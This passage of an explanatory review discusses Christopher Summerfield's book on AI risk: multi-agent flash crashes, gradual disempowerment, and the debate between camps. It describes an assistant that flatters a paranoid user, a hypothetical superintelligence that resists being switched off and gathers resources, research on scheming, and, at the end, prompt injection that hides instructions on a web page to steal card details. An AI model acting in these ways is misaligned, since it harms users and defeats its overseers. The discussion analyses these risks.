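Summerfield compares the danger to a flash crash, a sudden fall in share prices that happens when trading programs react to one another. In the most famous case, on 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by about 5% in a few minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. According to regulators, one investor's program was selling a huge number of contracts at a rate set to 9% of the previous minute's trading. Other programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to each other, which increased trading and made the first program sell even faster.

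Much simpler programs can also produce absurd results together. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon were using software to price the same book about flies. One program set its price at 1.27 times its rival's, and the other set its price at 0.998 times the first one's. Each round of changes raised both prices by about 27%, until one copy cost more than $23 million. Either rule would have been harmless if a person had been setting the other seller's price.

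Summerfield expects many people to have a personal AI that deals with the world for them, and so with other people's AIs. He imagines these agents forming a second social economy alongside the human one. People have evolved norms that usually stop quarrels and panics from getting out of hand. He sees no reason to expect AI agents to have such norms, and doesn't think anyone knows what would restrain them instead.

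AI agents could cause problems even if each one did exactly what its owner asked. Summerfield says that in some places people can make money by suing on spurious grounds, because defendants would rather settle than pay for a defence. Few people try it, since it takes legal knowledge and a lot of paperwork. Many more would if they only had to type a few sentences to an AI agent, and the courts are not prepared for that.

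He also finds the idea of a lone superintelligence rather strange. He told Nautilus that if he stranded a person and a chimp on a desert island, he would bet on the chimp to survive longer. Humans are powerful because we cooperate, so he thinks we should worry about what many fairly weak systems could do together. That is a good reason to study groups of AI systems, but not much of a reason to worry less about single ones, because a company can run thousands of copies of the same model, and they might cooperate better than thousands of strangers.

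One experiment suggests that the comparison with trading programs may not hold for language models. Sophia Kazinnik, a research scholar, told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) that agents based on language models stayed fairly close to what economic theory recommends and didn't overreact. She considers them safer for financial stability than agents that use Q-learning, an older method in which a program learns by trial and error. But she warned that changing the type of agent could lead to "completely different outcomes". Real markets would contain many types of agents, so her result is only mildly reassuring.

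Summerfield's long-term fear is what AI researchers call gradual disempowerment. People come to rely on AI in one area after another, and the interactions between the systems "sort of write us out of the equation". He told Metacast that large corporations already work a little like this, with rules and incentives that no one person can override. Corporations move slowly because people have to email each other, but AI would move at "warp speed".

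Summerfield uses "control" to mean a predictable influence on what happens. He mentioned a measure of this called empowerment, which is roughly how much information a person's actions carry about what follows. A light switch that always works gives one bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question. A switch that does the opposite one time in ten gives only about half a bit, and one that works at random gives none. Summerfield thinks psychologists have greatly underestimated how much people need this kind of control, as opposed to rewards. Someone whose applications, bills and complaints all went through systems that nobody understood might be well off and still have very little control.

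### Assistants that tell people what they want to hear

Social media platforms already choose posts that confirm their users' opinions. Summerfield calls this "autopropaganda", and he expects personalised AI to strengthen it because a chatbot can make arguments in conversation.

Summerfield said in the Metacast interview that personalisation sounds attractive until you think of all the people whose beliefs you wouldn't want anyone to reinforce. Suppose a man believes that his neighbours are spying on him, and gives higher ratings to answers that take him seriously. An assistant that adapts to his ratings will agree with him more often. Unlike a newspaper, which has to satisfy many readers who disagree with each other, it only has to satisfy him. He becomes more certain, asks more leading questions and gets more agreement.

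Dependence can also develop because animals, including people, keep trying for a reward that comes unpredictably, in order to work out how to get it. Summerfield agreed with his interviewer that much of today's technology exploits this. He worries about the risks to mental health and about the power that companies will have over people who treat their products as friends. He doesn't want laws against frivolity, but he thinks children and other vulnerable people are a different matter. Some people have taken their own lives under the influence of a companion chatbot.

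### Three camps

The last part of the book, "Are we all doomed?", begins with a chapter called "Mêlée à trois", according to East Carolina University's library catalogue. Mitchell gives the fullest account of the three sides in her TLS essay.

Many AI safety researchers worry about existential risk, the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ends people's control over their future. In Mitchell's example, someone asks a superintelligent system to fix global warming, and it destroys us as part of the solution. It might do this without hating anyone, because getting rid of people is the most effective way to reduce emissions. It would also have a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, since both would help it with almost any goal.

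Effective accelerationists think AI will do so much good that governments shouldn't slow it down. Mitchell illustrates this optimism by quoting Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who predicted that triumphs such as "fixing the climate" and founding a space colony would become commonplace.

Summerfield calls the third camp "#AIhypers", which is confusing because its members think other people are hyping AI. They want more attention paid to the harm AI already does. Writing for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make a similar argument in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They criticise both those who hail AI as a saviour and those who call it an existential threat, though they say they also take long-term risks seriously.

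Summerfield doesn't fit neatly into any camp. He told Nautilus that AI would probably worsen existing problems, including job losses from automation, the concentration of capital in a few multinationals, misinformation, cyberattacks and the demand for energy and water. The third camp shares these concerns. But his fear of gradual disempowerment is closer to the first camp's concerns, since a permanent loss of human control counts as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survives. The notes to The Nick Standlea Show's *Ex–Google DeepMind Scientist, "The Real AI Threat is Losing Control", Christopher Summerfield* (2025) summarize his view as "losing control, not extinction". People who hear only that he doesn't expect extinction may underestimate how worried he is.

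### Wary or levelheaded?

Reviewers gave different impressions of how worried Summerfield is. Kirkus's reviewer describes him as "wary" of the new models and concerned that they are developing faster than our means of controlling them. The reviewer's examples include fake legal cases and stock market crashes, and the reviewer also reports Summerfield's call for developers, regulators and governments to coordinate their research. Reason's reviewer stresses that Summerfield doesn't believe language models will destroy humanity, but adds that he thinks it's shortsighted to dismiss what they can do.

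These readings are compatible, because someone can expect humanity to survive and still fear a crash. They also seem to draw on different chapters. The stock market crashes presumably come from "The intelligence flash crash", while a system that turns on its makers is more likely to be discussed in "Going rogue".

Publishers Weekly calls Summerfield "remarkably levelheaded" about what AI can do, but its review says almost nothing about the final chapters. Booklist's reviewer praises his balance and sees both "tremendous potential and very real danger" in the technology. Kavenna places him between the utopians and the prophets of doom, but this is a judgment of his temperament more than of any particular argument.

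Ordinary readers on Goodreads varied too. One wrote that Summerfield was neither a cheerleader nor a "doomer", while another said the scenarios in which AI wipes out humanity seemed to outnumber the rest. Both could be right, since an author may spend many pages on disasters he considers unlikely.

Mitchell distinguishes most sharply between the dangers. She calls the present harms "abundant". Language models can mislead lawyers and doctors who trust them by stating falsehoods confidently. The models also show racial and gender biases, and people use them to run scams, spread misinformation and fill the internet with junk. She expects manipulative personal assistants in the near future. She calls the alignment scenarios, about how to make a superintelligent system do what we want, more speculative and "science fiction-like".

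That was a fair description of the superintelligence in her example, which didn't exist. But a danger can be speculative and still be likely, and she doesn't argue that this one is unlikely. Her essay is the most detailed critical reply to the book, so it is surprising that she doesn't mention its most distinctive argument about risk, which concerns the interaction of many AI systems. Summerfield told Nautilus that this was his greatest worry. Flash crashes have happened, so the idea isn't pure science fiction, but nobody has yet seen what a whole society of personal assistants would do.

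### The missing reply from AI safety researchers

People who study existential risk are best placed to test that argument. Stuart Russell's endorsement is the clearest response from any of them, but in the quotation on the Penguin Random House page he doesn't say whether he agrees with Summerfield about the dangers. Searches of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where people often debate AI risk, found no substantive reply to the book.

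A useful reply might be to question whether the danger from many systems can be separated from the danger from one. Summerfield says that interacting agents will find ways of acting that may be "misaligned with human values", and safety researchers fear much the same of a single system. If engineers could reliably give one agent good values, they would have made some progress with the group, though the lawsuits show why that wouldn't be enough.

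Summerfield later co-wrote a paper criticising research on AI "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The paper's argument is separate from the book's.

### How the book has dated

Reason's reviewer says Summerfield's afterword, which updates the book, describes models as better tools for crime and fraud. A Goodreads reader quotes passages that Summerfield must also have written late, since one mentions a report from July 2024. The passages describe a growing suspicion that AI was "hitting a wall", with models better than the average person at many tasks but still worse than experts. Summerfield was waiting for a "Eureka moment", an idea too original to be a clever rearrangement of the training data.

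These late additions have held up less well than the worries he wrote about in 2023. Models kept improving quickly, and AI has since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. One Goodreads reviewer had already suggested in April 2025 that the book might underestimate the pace of change. Another made nearly the opposite complaint, that Summerfield assumed without argument that engineers would soon fix the models' problems.

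The forecast in the Publishers Weekly review, that assistants might book trips and pay bills within several years, has held up better, though it was a little cautious. When Summerfield spoke to the magazine in November 2024, Anthropic had already released a model that could operate a user's mouse and keyboard. OpenAI's Operator, which could fill in forms and make bookings in a web browser, followed in January 2025, before the book went on sale. Operator was slow and made mistakes, but by late 2026 agents were completing much longer jobs, including software work that would take a skilled person a day.

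Safety is a harder obstacle for AI assistants than skill. An assistant that books a hotel has to read the hotel's web page, where a criminal can hide instructions, such as an order to send the user's card details to another address. The model receives both the page and the user's request as text, and may follow the criminal's instructions instead of the user's. Mitchell lists this kind of attack among the near-term dangers of AI. It makes an assistant with access to a bank account much riskier than one that only answers questions.
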